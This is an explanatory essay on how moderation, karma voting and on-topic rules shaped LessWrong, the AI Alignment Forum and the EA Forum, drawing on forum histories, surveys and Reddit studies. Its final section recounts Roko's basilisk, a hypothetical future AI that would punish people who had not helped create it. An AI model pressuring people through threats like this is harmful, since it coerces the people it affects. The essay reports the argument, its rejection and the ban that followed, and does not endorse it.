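# How moderation and on-topic rules shaped alignment research forums

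## The forums and the question of what their rules changed

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, act in line with human values and intentions. Much of it first appeared on web forums rather than in journals because the field was small and had no settled methods, and the people in it wanted answers from one another faster than journals allowed.

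Much of this discussion has taken place on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Each has written and unwritten rules about what belongs there, who may post, whose votes count for more and what happens to people who make trouble.

When the AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018, its developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that a forum promised "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". A researcher who had studied philosophy at the University of North Carolina commented from experience that academic papers took ten times as long to write as forum posts on the same subjects, then years to publish, then more years to draw a reply from a stranger. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, reprinted the comment in its December 2025 fundraising appeal.

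A journal's editor and referees judge a paper before it is published. On a forum, voters and moderators do most of this judging after publication. Rules about voting and moderation therefore serve many of the same purposes as a journal's editorial policy, which is why their effects matter to the research.

### Where the forums came from

The earliest ancestor of these forums was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. Its first email went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. In November 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Robin Hanson became the principal writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality. Yudkowsky's posts there became the seed material for LessWrong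 in February 2009, and some early users came from SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*.

LessWrong's stated subject was and still is how to reason and decide better. Its founder, whose readers tended to be interested in both subjects, brought AI to the site. According to LessWrong's own short history, the site declined in 2015 and 2016, and a team led by Oliver Habryka then took it over and relaunched it on new software in 2017. The team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum's wiki.

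The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. According to the forum's wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*, it opened in 2014 with material from an older group blog, and a new version with a dedicated team followed in 2018. AI is one of several causes its users write about.

The AI Alignment Forum is the most specialized of the three. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. According to the EA Forum wiki (2020), a beta version appeared on 10 July 2018 and the full site on 29 October 2018. Only a small group of vetted members can post there directly.

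Lightcone runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum today, and the two sites share code, a database and user accounts. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Forum. Sarah Cheng, who had led it for about two years, left in 2026 and handed responsibility for the forum and its moderators to Toby Tremlett. In her farewell post, *Moving on from the EA Forum* (Cheng, 2026), she put the staff time spent on the site at a little over one and a half full-time positions.

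### The path of a post

Suppose a graduate student who has never used LessWrong submits an essay there on how a language model might hide what it knows. Most of what follows comes from the FAQ that LessWrong published in June 2019 and has since partly updated.

A moderator reads the essay first, because moderators review every new user's first post or comment. If they reject it, it goes to a separate section for rejected material. They can reject *machine-written text*, meaning text that a large language model (LLM) produced or substantially rewrote, when it breaks the site's policy. If the student becomes an *approved user*, later contributions appear without prior review.

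LessWrong accepts posts on almost any subject, but its moderators then sort them into *frontpage* posts and *personal blog* posts. Frontpage posts are visible to everyone by default. Personal blog posts mainly reach people who tick a box on the homepage or open the author's profile, although comments on them still appear in the homepage's feed of recent discussion. A frontpage post should be broadly relevant to the site's interests, should not depend on current events, and should try to explain rather than persuade. This is an *on-topic rule*, a written or customary rule about which subjects belong on a forum or in its prominent places. The student's essay would probably qualify for the frontpage, but a complaint about how an AI safety organization treats its staff probably would not, even if the student argued it well.

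Readers then vote to add points to the essay or take them away. The points that a post, comment or user collects from other people are its *karma*. The moderators ask users to read an upvote as "I want to see more of this", which is not quite the same as "this is correct". A user who feels strongly can hold the button down to cast a *strong vote*, which counts for more. *Vote weight*, the number of points a vote adds or removes, also rises with the voter's own karma. The homepage ranks recent posts by a formula that rewards karma and penalizes age, so a well-liked essay stays in view longer and more people get the chance to vote on it.

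Comments also receive karma. Since 2022 they have had a separate *agreement vote*, which counts how many readers think the comment is right and does not affect its karma. A reader can therefore upvote an objection as worth hearing and still mark it as mistaken. *Author moderation* lets a post's author delete comments or bar particular users from commenting on that author's posts. LessWrong grants this power only above a certain karma, so the student would not have it yet. If readers heavily downvote the student's contributions, the software imposes a *rate limit*, a cap on how often the student may post or comment.

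Any member of the Alignment Forum can move a LessWrong post or comment about alignment to that forum, a step called *promotion*. A promoted post then shows a second score, which counts only votes from people who can vote on the Alignment Forum. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong.

LessWrong's moderators "curate" about three frontpage posts a week and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. More than half of the subscribers typically open the email. Curation draws only on the frontpage, so a post that a moderator has filed as a personal blog post has practically no chance of being curated. LessWrong also holds an *annual review*, a vote on which older posts have held up.

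The EA Forum works similarly. According to its user manual, the homepage combines recent posts, which stay up longer the more upvotes they get, with a curated post, some older recommendations and a running list of new comments. One difference is that LessWrong publicly displays rejected submissions. In 2026 Sarah Cheng was still arguing that the EA Forum should do the same.

### Three outcomes and how to observe them

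The rules could have affected the quality of ideas, the range of views and the recruitment of researchers. Nobody can measure these directly, so arguments about them rely on indirect measures.

Karma is the most readily available proxy for quality. Lightcone Infrastructure used it this way after hosting Inkhaven, a November 2025 residency at which 41 writers undertook to publish something every day. It defended the quality of the results partly by citing their average karma of 50, compared with 27.8 for everything else on LessWrong that month. That is some evidence that readers liked the posts, but karma also depends on the forum's rules. If a forum changes who may vote, or how much each vote counts, average karma will change even if the essays are no better. Visibility also brings votes, which bring more readers. One user commenting under LessWrong's FAQ complained that good early comments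 stay on top and keep collecting karma while good late ones are hardly noticed. The annual review reduces this head start, but it still relies on the community to judge its own work.

The range of views is harder to measure. One can count the different subjects among each month's highest-scoring posts. A user whom Lightcone quotes did roughly this by eye and found the top posts of November 2025 much broader and more interesting than those of September. But this count doesn't measure the range of opinions, because posts on different subjects can share every important assumption and posts on one subject can disagree about everything. It also leaves out people who decided not to write after seeing the rules or how other newcomers fared.

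Surveys provide some evidence about recruitment. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked people it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks which organizations and writings had been important in leading them to that work. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. When the 2023 respondents picked their top four influences from a long list, roughly 40 chose LessWrong (not counting Yudkowsky's writing, which was listed separately and got 45), and roughly 125 chose 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. This is strong evidence that LessWrong recruited some people, but the survey left out anyone who found LessWrong, disliked the reception and went into another field. Eli Rose, a grantmaker on the team that ran the survey, made much the same point in a comment that Lightcone reprinted. The respondents were there because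 something had worked for them, and Rose doubted that the survey captured negative effects well. Respondents also credited LessWrong as a whole, so the results can't show how much of its influence came from the essays, the other users or the moderation.

### Why cause is hard to establish

If one of these measures improved after a forum changed a rule, the improvement would combine the effect of the rule with the effect of everything else that happened in the same period. The usual way to separate the two is to find a group that the rule did not affect, use its change over the same period to estimate the other effects, and subtract that estimate from the total, but no forum kept such a group.

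*T* has often been large. The relaunch of LessWrong in 2017 brought new leadership, new software and its first full-time developers, all within a year. Activity recovered, but that alone doesn't show which change revived it, or whether growing public interest in AI would have done so anyway. Even more changed at once in 2025. By Lightcone Infrastructure's account, almost twice as many people visited LessWrong as in earlier years, and submissions of new content more than tripled, with much of it breaking the policy on AI writing. The team also moved the site to a different software framework, rebuilt the moderators' tools, put a new feed on the front page and announced some high-profile bans. In November, the Inkhaven writers supplied 212 of the month's 748 posts. If discussion got better or worse that year, there are at least half a dozen possible explanations.

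The EA Forum has the same problem. Its activity fell after a surge around FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was a major source of effective altruist funding until it collapsed in November 2022. The forum's staff later shrank from about five full-time positions to about two, while CEA shifted the team's goals toward growth.

Changes in traffic sometimes also lead to changes in the rules. LessWrong opens its guide for new users by explaining that many more people had recently been finding the site. If the average newcomer's comment had got worse in the following months, someone reading the figures carelessly might have blamed the guide for a problem it was meant to address.

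The Alignment Forum and LessWrong overlap too much to serve as comparison groups for each other, since everything on the first appears on the second. LessWrong and the EA Forum are a better pair, but they share many users and copy each other's features. Agreement voting was still an experiment on LessWrong in July 2022, and the EA Forum announced its own version that September. A couple of months is very little time to detect a difference in something that changes as slowly as the quality of argument.

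A randomized test would avoid most of these problems. LessWrong could randomly decide, for each new post, whether readers see its karma during the first day. Any later difference between the two groups of posts, beyond what chance would produce, would be the effect of showing the score. The result would be trustworthy, but it would cover only one feature, over a short period, among the people who happened to be there. Many of the disputed rules can't be applied to some users and not others. Banning an abrasive critic, for example, changes the conversation for everyone, including any users the experimenter meant to leave unaffected. Testing such a rule properly would require randomizing whole communities, and three are far too few. Sites such as Reddit have enough, with thousands of separate communities, but a finding from there would apply to alignment research only if people in both places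 would react to the rule in much the same way.

A before-and-after comparison without a control can show that something changed and when. It is stronger evidence that a rule caused the change when the change is sudden, coincides with the rule and has no other obvious explanation. Lightcone's chart, for instance, shows a jump in rejected posts in March 2025. Habryka's team attributes the jump to the release of an especially flattering version of the chatbot model GPT-4o, and that may well be right. A sharp rise in rejections doesn't necessarily mean that moderators became stricter.

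Moderators' testimony is good evidence of why they made a rule, how they apply it, and what ordinary readers don't see, such as deleted comments and voting patterns. But moderators can't see what the forum would have been like without the rule any more than the rest of us can. They may also have a motive to present their work favorably. Lightcone described its achievements in an appeal for about $2 million, though the appeal also reprinted a critic who advised against donating. Sarah Cheng was leaving and had less reason to promote the forum, which gives some weight to the farewell post's admissions that "drama" drew the most engagement and produced the worst comment sections, and that technical improvements which had seemed certain to help barely changed the figures. Cheng supported displaying rejected submissions and expected fewer people to post in the short term as a result, but did not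 claim to know whether the forum would have more or fewer users in the long run.

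## Who leaves when standards fall: the argument for strict moderation

The moderators of these forums had a theory to guide them but no experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the theory in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), about two months after LessWrong opened, and moderators still use it. The LessWrong team linked to the essay in April 2023, when an influx of new users led them to change their moderation policy, and Sarah Cheng linked to it in the 2026 post about leaving the EA Forum.

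### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky claimed that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. The decline starts when someone arrives whose contributions are clearly worse than everyone else's. Yudkowsky thought the damage was greatest when this person posts a lot, or is just articulate enough that the regulars feel obliged to reply, because the corrections then take over the conversation. The regulars stay for now because they have already invested in the site, but fewer good newcomers join. Then another such person arrives, and the two begin talking to each other. Some old members then leave, starting with those who have the highest standards and the best opportunities elsewhere.

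A moderator could stop this early by removing the first offender. Yudkowsky thought that moderators usually hesitate because removal looks like censorship, and because the case for it is weak while the community is still thriving and has only one fool. He expected people from universities to be especially reluctant. A university can allow free speech in its seminars because high fees and the fear of bad grades already keep most disruptive people out or quiet, whereas anyone can join a website. He also blamed an egalitarian instinct against letting anyone take charge. If members already distrust one another, they tend to see enforcement as an attempt to seize power.

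Yudkowsky wanted voters to do most of the moderating on LessWrong. The communities he had watched decay had trusted their moderators too little, but they had no karma system. Because LessWrong had one, its users had to trust their own judgment. He guessed that when a user wanted to downvote a comment as low-quality but hesitated for fear of groupthink, the comment really was low-quality at least nine times out of ten.

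His evidence was his own experience of mailing lists and similar places, often as the person running the server. He gave no figures and spent little time on the danger of abusive moderators. He wrote that a community whose moderators really are abusive is probably not worth saving, and that people allege abuse more often than it happens.

### A toy example

The departures could matter more than the bad posts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a forum has three groups of equal size, whose posts have quality 10, 8 and 6. Each group leaves if the forum's average falls more than 2 points below its own quality. Two more groups of the same size, both with quality 4, then join one after the other.

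| What happens | Groups present | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 8, 6 | 8 |
| A group of newcomers joins | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 7 |
| The 10s leave | 8, 6, 4 | 6 |
| Another group of newcomers joins | 8, 6, 4, 4 | 5.5 |
| The 8s leave | 6, 4, 4 | about 4.7 |

The newcomers' contributions alone would have lowered the average from 8 to 6.4. The departures lowered it by another 1.7 points, a slightly larger drop.

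The result depends heavily on how large a gap members will tolerate. The 10s start at their limit, so any decline drives them out. If every group tolerated a gap of 3, the 10s would still leave eventually but the 8s would stay, and the average would end at 5.5. With a gap of 4, nobody would leave.

Newcomers in the example also never improve. If the first group learned to write at level 6 before the next one arrived, the forum would still lose the 10s, but the 8s would stay and the average would be 6. Everyone in the example also judges the forum by its average contribution, which may be wrong for a site that sorts by karma. If voting hid everything the newcomers wrote, readers would still see an average of 8 and have no reason to leave.

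The example does support Yudkowsky's advice to act early. Removing both groups of newcomers before anyone has left brings the average back to 8, but removing them at the end leaves only the 6s. This assumes that people who leave don't come back. It also assumes that moderation has no downsides, such as people leaving because a moderator deleted their comment or because the forum has become too stiff to enjoy.

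### The decline of the first LessWrong

Use of LessWrong did decline. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, a 2017 summary of the site's Google Analytics records, reports 52.2 million page views over almost eight years, with a general decline from early 2012. The LessWrong team's *Data Analysis of LW* (2019) found that most measures peaked around 2011, then held steady or fell slowly until what the team called the Great Decline of 2015–2017. By the end of that period, practically no new users were commenting.

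The lack of new commenters only partly fits the essay. Yudkowsky predicted that a declining site would attract fewer good people, but he expected fools to keep arriving, and in the old site's last years hardly anyone arrived. An earlier influx may have already done the damage. One user wrote in 2016 that LessWrong had done almost nothing about a wave of people who wanted to debate philosophy without having read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays. This user had nearly stopped commenting because it was no longer rewarding, which is the kind of departure the essay describes.

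Neither analysis measured whether the best contributors left first. According to the 2019 analysis, many of the most significant past contributors were still visiting the site, though they posted and commented far less. Some may have returned for the relaunch. But if many had been reading all along, leaving is less final than in the toy example, and late improvements to a forum are worth more.

The best-known user to leave was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had written on LessWrong as Yvain and went on to start the blog Slate Star Codex. According to another user, Alexander gave LessWrong's custom of avoiding politics as one of his reasons. If so, he left partly because a rule was too strict for him, and much of the discussion moved with him. Yudkowsky also stopped being active, and other users understood that he preferred Facebook because he could block tiresome commenters there. Yudkowsky's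 departure fits the argument of his essay better than Alexander's does, although it left LessWrong itself no better protected from such commenters.

The LessWrong community itself may not have shrunk much. Its 2016 survey drew 3,083 responses, more than twice as many as the previous one, though some increase was to be expected because the organizers had aimed it at people who had moved to other sites. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), the survey began as market research for a new website, so it asked what was wrong with LessWrong and what people wanted from a successor.

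### Mass downvoting in 2014

Yudkowsky had told users to trust themselves and downvote. By 2014 one user was doing so on a scale the site was not prepared for. After a complaint, an administrator at Trike, the company that maintained the software, found that an account called Eugine_Nier had downvoted more than half of the complainant's comments, hundreds in all. Kaj Sotala, a volunteer moderator, asked for reports on other people who had complained and found that the same account was by far the biggest downvoter of six of them. In one case it had cast 26 times as many downvotes as the next-biggest downvoter.

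When Sotala asked for an explanation, the user replied that the karma system was failing to keep out weak material, and that the votes were a way of "weeding" out people who were not rational enough. Yudkowsky might have made the first complaint himself, but he had asked people to vote on comments that seemed bad, while this user was going through people's entire histories to drive them away. Sotala banned the account permanently in July 2014.

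Some targets described the effect of the downvoting in the comments on *[moderator action] Eugine_Nier is now banned for mass downvote harassment* (2014). One visited less and posted much less after it began, but wasn't sure it was the only reason, since people were also complaining about the quality of posts at the time. In *Downvote stalkers* (2014), a user reported that several people at meetups had said they used to post a lot, were mass-downvoted, and now commented only on Alexander's blog. Much of this is secondhand, and it comes from a thread that attracted people with a grievance, but it makes it likely that the voting drove some contributors away.

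It probably did not start the decline, which began in early 2012, two years before the ban. The dates don't quite rule that out, because one user listed suspected cases going back to January 2012.

The case also showed how little moderation there was. In *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?* (2014), Sotala explained that he had been given his powers to fight spam and did not feel entitled to decide alone. The ban stopped the user from posting, but the user could still vote for the first three weeks. The same person then kept coming back under new names. About two years later, another moderator announced the latest bans and reassured newcomers that the site banned fewer than one account a year, not counting spammers.

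Some users, including at least one target, wanted to take away the offender's votes instead of banning him, because some of his comments were good. The software made this difficult, since moderators could not reverse the votes of the later accounts or spot accounts that voted without ever commenting. By January 2017, one person's abuse had led the site to temporarily turn off downvotes, the tool Yudkowsky was relying on, for everyone. Users complained in *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1* (2017) that they could not hide bad comments.

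### Salamon's plea and the rival explanations

On 27 November 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, published *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. Salamon argued that the world was in danger and that, to help, the community had to think cumulatively about technical problems in AI safety and much else. In Salamon's view, this required a single conversation, in which people share terms, build on arguments the group has accepted and answer objections instead of ignoring them, as well as a set of posts that everyone could be assumed to have read. Salamon wrote that LessWrong used to provide this but that no place did any longer, though people in the community were still writing good things.

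This loss differs from the one in Yudkowsky's essay. If the 10s in the toy example leave and write just as well on their own blogs, the world still has their essays, but an author who ignores an objection no longer has to face readers who have all seen it. Salamon's argument can also count against strict moderation, since banning people divides the conversation too. A critic of a 2025 ban made this point against LessWrong's later moderators in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*.

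Salamon's post drew 365 comments, many offering theories of what had gone wrong. One long comment blamed a founder who had left without handing over to anyone, the avoidance of politics, and a design that required authors to publish on LessWrong instead of linking to their blogs. It also blamed the site's bad reputation and its code, which derived from Reddit's. A volunteer programmer's account supports the complaint about the code. The programmer described spending four to six hours trying to understand it, then giving up after estimating that a first trivial contribution would take another 10 to 15.

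Commenters disagreed most directly about enforcement. Some thought that telling newcomers to read the Sequences had saved a lot of repetition. Another replied that people often followed this advice only to find that someone had already raised their objection in the comments there and received no answer. In this commenter's view, the regulars had been too quick to dismiss people, which had made the site look like a cult. Both views could be right, since a forum can tolerate too many bad comments and also dismiss some good ones.

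The argument that low standards drive good contributors away came up again in January 2017. One user argued that cutting bad content from 50% to 30% would help by more than the 20-point drop alone, because some good contributors would keep visiting at 30% but not at 50%. Another doubted that spam and bad comments were the main problem, and predicted that removing them would leave the site much as it was, "but emptier".

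None of these explanations accounts for the whole decline, and several depend on one another. Because there was no clear owner, nobody fixed the code. The bad code kept moderators from stopping the vote abuse, which gave people a reason to follow Alexander elsewhere. Many commenters agreed that someone had to be in charge and proposed a "benevolent dictator for life". A number of them nominated Vaniver, an existing moderator.

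### The relaunch vote

In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), the new team promised veteran users a vote on whether the new site should take over the old address, as an "escape valve" in case the project was going in the wrong direction. *Leaving beta* (2018) limited the vote to users who had at least 1,000 karma when the team announced it in September 2017, and said the move would not happen if more than half of the votes were against it.

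*LW Migration Announcement* (2018) reports that 102 of 376 eligible users voted to migrate and 15 voted to turn the old site into an archive. Migration received 87% of the votes cast, but only 27% of eligible users voted for it because more than two thirds didn't vote. Most of the veterans who voted preferred a new LessWrong to an archive, but the vote wasn't about how strict moderation should be, and newer or less popular users couldn't take part.

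The site recovered unevenly. By the time of the 2019 analysis, about 75% as many people were posting each month as in the past, and more new users were voting than ever, but commenting remained far below its old level. The median post was about 1,000 words, twice as long as before. The team had asked Yudkowsky to publish the book *Inadequate Equilibria* on the site in October 2017 to draw people in, so the founder's return may also have contributed to the recovery.

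### Sudden growth on Reddit

Reddit offers a better test of whether a large influx of newcomers ruins a community. It used to subscribe every new user automatically to a short list of "default" communities, or subreddits. Administrators chose which subreddits to add, so the growth that followed was largely independent of what a community had just done. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) studied ten subreddits that became defaults in July 2013 or May 2014, using 45.7 million comments. One of them, for absurd but true news stories, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to more than 3 million in a year.

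The researchers compared the 12 months before the change with the 6 months around it and the 12 after that. The average comment score fell by 0.35 points during the middle period, against a baseline of about 4.9 in the reference subreddit, and then rose to 0.30 above its old level. Complaints about bad posts, which the team detected by searching for phrases such as "shitpost", fell from about 1.2% of comments to 1.1%. The subreddits' subjects did not drift toward those of Reddit in general. One change for the worse was that users concentrated on a smaller proportion of the posts as the communities grew.

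These results contradict the idea that a large influx normally starts a downward spiral, but they are weaker evidence that quality held up. A score is upvotes minus downvotes, so it can rise because more people are voting, and many of the new voters were newcomers. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they did not separate old members from new ones, so the old members could have been unhappy, or gone, without the averages showing it. Scores also rose steadily in a similar subreddit that never became a default, which suggests that growth did not cause the later improvement. That subreddit had no dip, however, so the newcomers probably caused the dip.

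The evidence supports Yudkowsky's remedy, strict moderation, more than his diagnosis. In months when moderators deleted more than about 10% of comments, average scores were 0.61 points higher, a larger difference than either of the changes over time. The comparison controls for lasting differences between the subreddits, but not for anything else that changed when moderators became more active. All ten communities also had moderators, so the study can't show what happens to a community without moderation.

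To explain why some of the ten kept growing and others levelled off, the team proposed a simple formula for the number of active users, *M*:

*M* next month = (1 − *p*) × *M* this month + *c*

If *c* people join a community each month and each member has a chance *p* of leaving that month, the community stops growing when arrivals equal departures, at a size of *c*/*p*. With 1,000 people joining each month and a tenth of the members leaving, it settles at 10,000. Doubling the arrivals doubles that to 20,000, as long as *p* stays the same. Yudkowsky argues, in effect, that bad newcomers raise *p*, especially for the best members. If *p* doubled as well, the community would be back at 10,000, with twice as many new members each month. LessWrong seems to have been near such a balance in 2019, when its team found that new arrivals roughly matched the users who failed to return.

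Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill studied one of the ten subreddits, r/NoSleep, in *Surviving an “Eternal September”* (2016). The title refers to the America Online users who overwhelmed Usenet, an old discussion network, in the 1990s. Members of r/NoSleep write horror stories, and commenters must pretend the stories are true, so even praising the writing breaks the rules. The subreddit had about 240,000 subscribers when it became a default in May 2014 and more than 2 million a year later, according to a summary by the Community Data Science Collective.

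The researchers interviewed 12 people, who mostly thought the community had come through well. They credited about a dozen well-organized moderators, who drafted announcements together in a private subreddit to keep enforcement consistent. Ordinary members helped by downvoting rule-breaking comments until the site hid them, much as Yudkowsky had wanted LessWrong's users to do. Software caught simple violations, reminded people of the rules as they typed and limited each user to one story a day.

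But strictness drove people away too. After the influx, moderators tightened the rule that stories must be believable and barred supernatural ones, which annoyed established users who felt they could handle such material. One writer said he now contributed less because of it. The toy example leaves out people like him, good contributors who leave because of the rules meant to keep them. Kiene and colleagues may have missed others, since they managed to recruit only one self-described former member. They offered their explanations as propositions for others to test, and warned that methods which prevent a short-term disaster may deter newcomers once growth slows.

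### A garden kept too well

In 2011, a moderator of Elitist Jerks, a forum about the computer game World of Warcraft, replied to Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong. Members of Elitist Jerks worked out the game's hidden mathematics and modeled how best to play each type of character. Its moderators had enforced high standards for six years, partly by forbidding questions whose answers were already available. The moderator said that the discussion had stayed rigorous and that the team had begun to wonder whether they had moderated too well.

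Discussion of anything people couldn't quantify had almost died out, even in threads set aside for it, because the atmosphere intimidated anyone who wasn't analytically minded. The remaining improvements to the models were too small to notice in play. The community depended on a few dozen people who maintained those models, and anyone who quit was hard to replace.

The moderator could not show that strictness caused all this. Members of a forum that has solved most of its problem will run out of things to say under any rules. A player who had once been reprimanded there blamed the forum's contempt for people rather than its standards. Moderators posted their reprimands publicly, often with a sarcastic remark, and one defender said the harsh words were a deliberate filter. If the player was right, more polite moderators could have kept the same standards and lost fewer people.

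One of its rules did more direct harm. Moderators did not let anyone question a model's output without detailed proof of an error. This kept out ill-informed complaints, but by the moderator's own account it also led readers to trust the unreliable models as much as the best ones.

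## Rules about which subjects belong

LessWrong and the EA Forum, like Elitist Jerks, have separate places for subjects their moderators don't want at the center. The moderators rarely delete a post for being off topic, but they decide how many people are likely to see it.

### Frontpage and personal blog

LessWrong's moderators want members to write about whatever matters to them without worrying whether it belongs. The frontpage tests limit how much of this writing first-time visitors see. Political arguments, discussions of the community and complaints about the site normally go on members' personal blogs, though the moderators make exceptions for their own announcements.

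After moving a post off the frontpage and meeting some resistance, one moderator argued in *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction* that readers should have one place where they can expect not to run into internal disputes or politics. The moderator contrasted this with a Facebook wall, where interesting conversations often turned into tribal fights. Another moderator added that nobody should need to know the social scene around AI risk to follow the frontpage. If the rule works as intended, it helps newcomers most, since they don't know the scene.

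Moderators decide which posts belong on the frontpage, but where posts start out has varied. In January 2018, according to *1/9/2018 Update Frontpage Views* (2018), anyone could post to the frontpage, and moderators moved a post only if it broke the guidelines. They expected to raise the requirements as the site grew, and eventually to let only users with higher karma post there. The moderator Ben Pace, in *About LessWrong 2.0*, described the opposite arrangement, in which the team promoted the posts that fit. When moderators are busy, the first arrangement lets everyone see posts the team hasn't looked at yet, while the second leaves them visible to hardly anyone.

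The moderators don't always agree on the tests either. In one case a moderator put a contentious post on the frontpage and another moved it back. The second moderator explained that the site's guidance was still to avoid political topics, while Oliver Habryka and a colleague now cared more about whether a post would stay relevant. A careful analysis of a political question could stay relevant but still go against the guidance.

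An author whose post stays off the frontpage loses readers, the moderators' active help with the comments, and any chance of curation. Moderators also sometimes hide the comments on a personal blog post from the homepage's feed of recent discussion if they think the conversation has become too political or unproductive. This removes the main way a stranger might have found the conversation. In return, the author needs only 50 karma, instead of 2,000, to moderate the comments.

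Any reader can undo all this by ticking a box, but when the moderators asked users how to improve the system, one was surprised to learn that the box existed. After finding it, the user complained that it looked just like the buttons around it and was on the wrong side of the screen. If many readers also miss the box, the default setting matters much more than the option to change it.

### Politics

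LessWrong's custom of avoiding politics goes back to its early years, and users often sum it up in Yudkowsky's phrase "politics is the mind-killer". *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* justifies avoiding politics more by the risk of losing users than by how badly people argue about it. Some people want to avoid politics because it bores them, could harm their reputation or gives their enemies something to attack. They leave if a forum becomes political, even if they liked everything else about it. The moderators therefore chose to make presidential politics less visible without forbidding it. Yudkowsky similarly argued that fools drive people away from a forum.

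The EA Forum's moderators set out their rule on political posts in *Politics on the EA Forum*, written during a US presidential campaign. They allow political posts but keep two kinds on the personal blog. The first is any post for or against particular candidates, including one that neutrally asks what people think of a candidate, since the answers will mostly be advocacy. The second is any post about a policy with only a tenuous connection to effective altruism's main causes, such as a candidate's position on gun rights. Posts about a method for scoring any candidate or a campaign to increase Canadian foreign aid can go on the frontpage. The moderators may make exceptions, for example if a party that wanted to destroy civilization were leading the polls in a country with nuclear weapons.

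This rule is more specific than LessWrong's, but it relies on a list of main causes that nobody has officially drawn up. A user who objected to the rule pointed this out. The user also argued that effective altruists are supposed to look for neglected ways to do good, and that the rule would make it harder to notice one that was political. The user thought the 2024 US election might have been such a case, and proposed a trial period with political posts on the frontpage.

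The trial would have been useful, because both sides were relying on the same limited evidence. Another user asked for examples of political discussions that had harmed the forum, and remembered past ones as quite civil. They may have been civil because effective altruists are unusually restrained, or because the rule had kept out most of the heated discussions. In *Politics and the EA Forum*, a commenter defended low visibility for partisan US politics, which they thought was easy to identify and clearly hard to discuss rationally. They wanted the same treatment for controversies within the community.

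Readers can also mistake a decision about subject for a judgment of quality. Many EA Forum users assumed the Frontpage was for better posts, so the staff had to explain that they sorted posts between the Frontpage and a separate Community section by topic alone. One moderator who had pushed for moving a disputed post to the personal blog later concluded that the team should write longer explanations and always make clear that criticism was welcome.

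### Two bans on talk about AI

LessWrong's first on-topic rule restricted discussion of AI. When Yudkowsky established the site in 2009, he asked users not to mention the singularity or artificial general intelligence until the end of April. The site's About page described the rule as a way to prevent "topic drift" while the community was getting started. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, users also joked about "The Institute that Must Not be Named", meaning the organization that is now MIRI. Not everyone had read the About page, and when one user tried to stop a thread about AI by saying that the subject had to wait until May, another was astonished that LessWrong had a schedule.

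In a comment on *sunwillrise's Shortform*, a long-time contributor remembered the old LessWrong as a general technology site, closer to Hacker News than to the Alignment Forum. A ban of about two months can't explain that by itself, but it meant the first regulars had come for something other than AI.

The second ban was unplanned and lasted for years. In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument about a kind of superintelligent AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, which would act on humanity's combined and idealized preferences. Roko argued that such an AI might punish people who had known it was possible and had not donated to help create it. The punishment would come too late to change what they had done, but people who predicted it might donate to avoid it, so the AI might have a reason to be the kind that carries out such threats. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI like this.

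The threat in the argument now known as Roko's basilisk would work only if each side knew a great deal about the other. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, people and a future AI don't appear to have that kind of knowledge or trust. Other users promptly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject. In his reply, which IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* reprints, he wrote that a superintelligence has a motive to blackmail you only if you think in detail about whether it would. Another passage from the exchange describes someone at Yudkowsky's institute who had terrible nightmares about the idea.

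Yudkowsky's later account had a different emphasis. He said he had never thought Roko was right, but had been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that could get its readers tortured would immediately publish it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* quotes this account but still criticizes the ban. Its reasoning is that shouting at Roko in public was a bad way to keep people from looking at the argument if it might be repairable, and that a years-long ban taught nobody how to handle information that really is dangerous if it was not.

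The ban drew attention to the basilisk, as the Alignment Forum's entry explicitly states. The subject reached the webcomic xkcd and, in July 2014, Slate, whose article described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by it. Several outside accounts also reversed the argument, presenting it as a reason to give money to AI research. Users could have corrected this on LessWrong if they had been free to discuss it. A commenter on *Todays xkcd* thought that Yudkowsky had little right to complain about people learning of the basilisk from RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, after he had forbidden discussion of it on LessWrong for years.

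Deletions on the internet can succeed, but as one user replied, nobody hears about the ones that do. The same user described a bot on Reddit's technology forum that removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's deletion was highly conspicuous because many people had already read the post and he had insulted its author in public. The case is good evidence against deleting posts that way, but little evidence about quiet removals, which have their own problems.

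The damage to trust is easier to trace to the ban, because the people affected gave it as their reason. Roko removed all of his other contributions, and one user who was angry about the deletion didn't blame him. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, another user, waitingforgodel, announced a plan to retaliate each time Yudkowsky censored something by promoting a law that would make a dangerous first AI slightly more likely. The user was also building a website to list posts as they disappeared from LessWrong. This was one person's extreme reaction, but it shows how the ban turned a dispute about an obscure argument into one about whether users could trust the person in charge.

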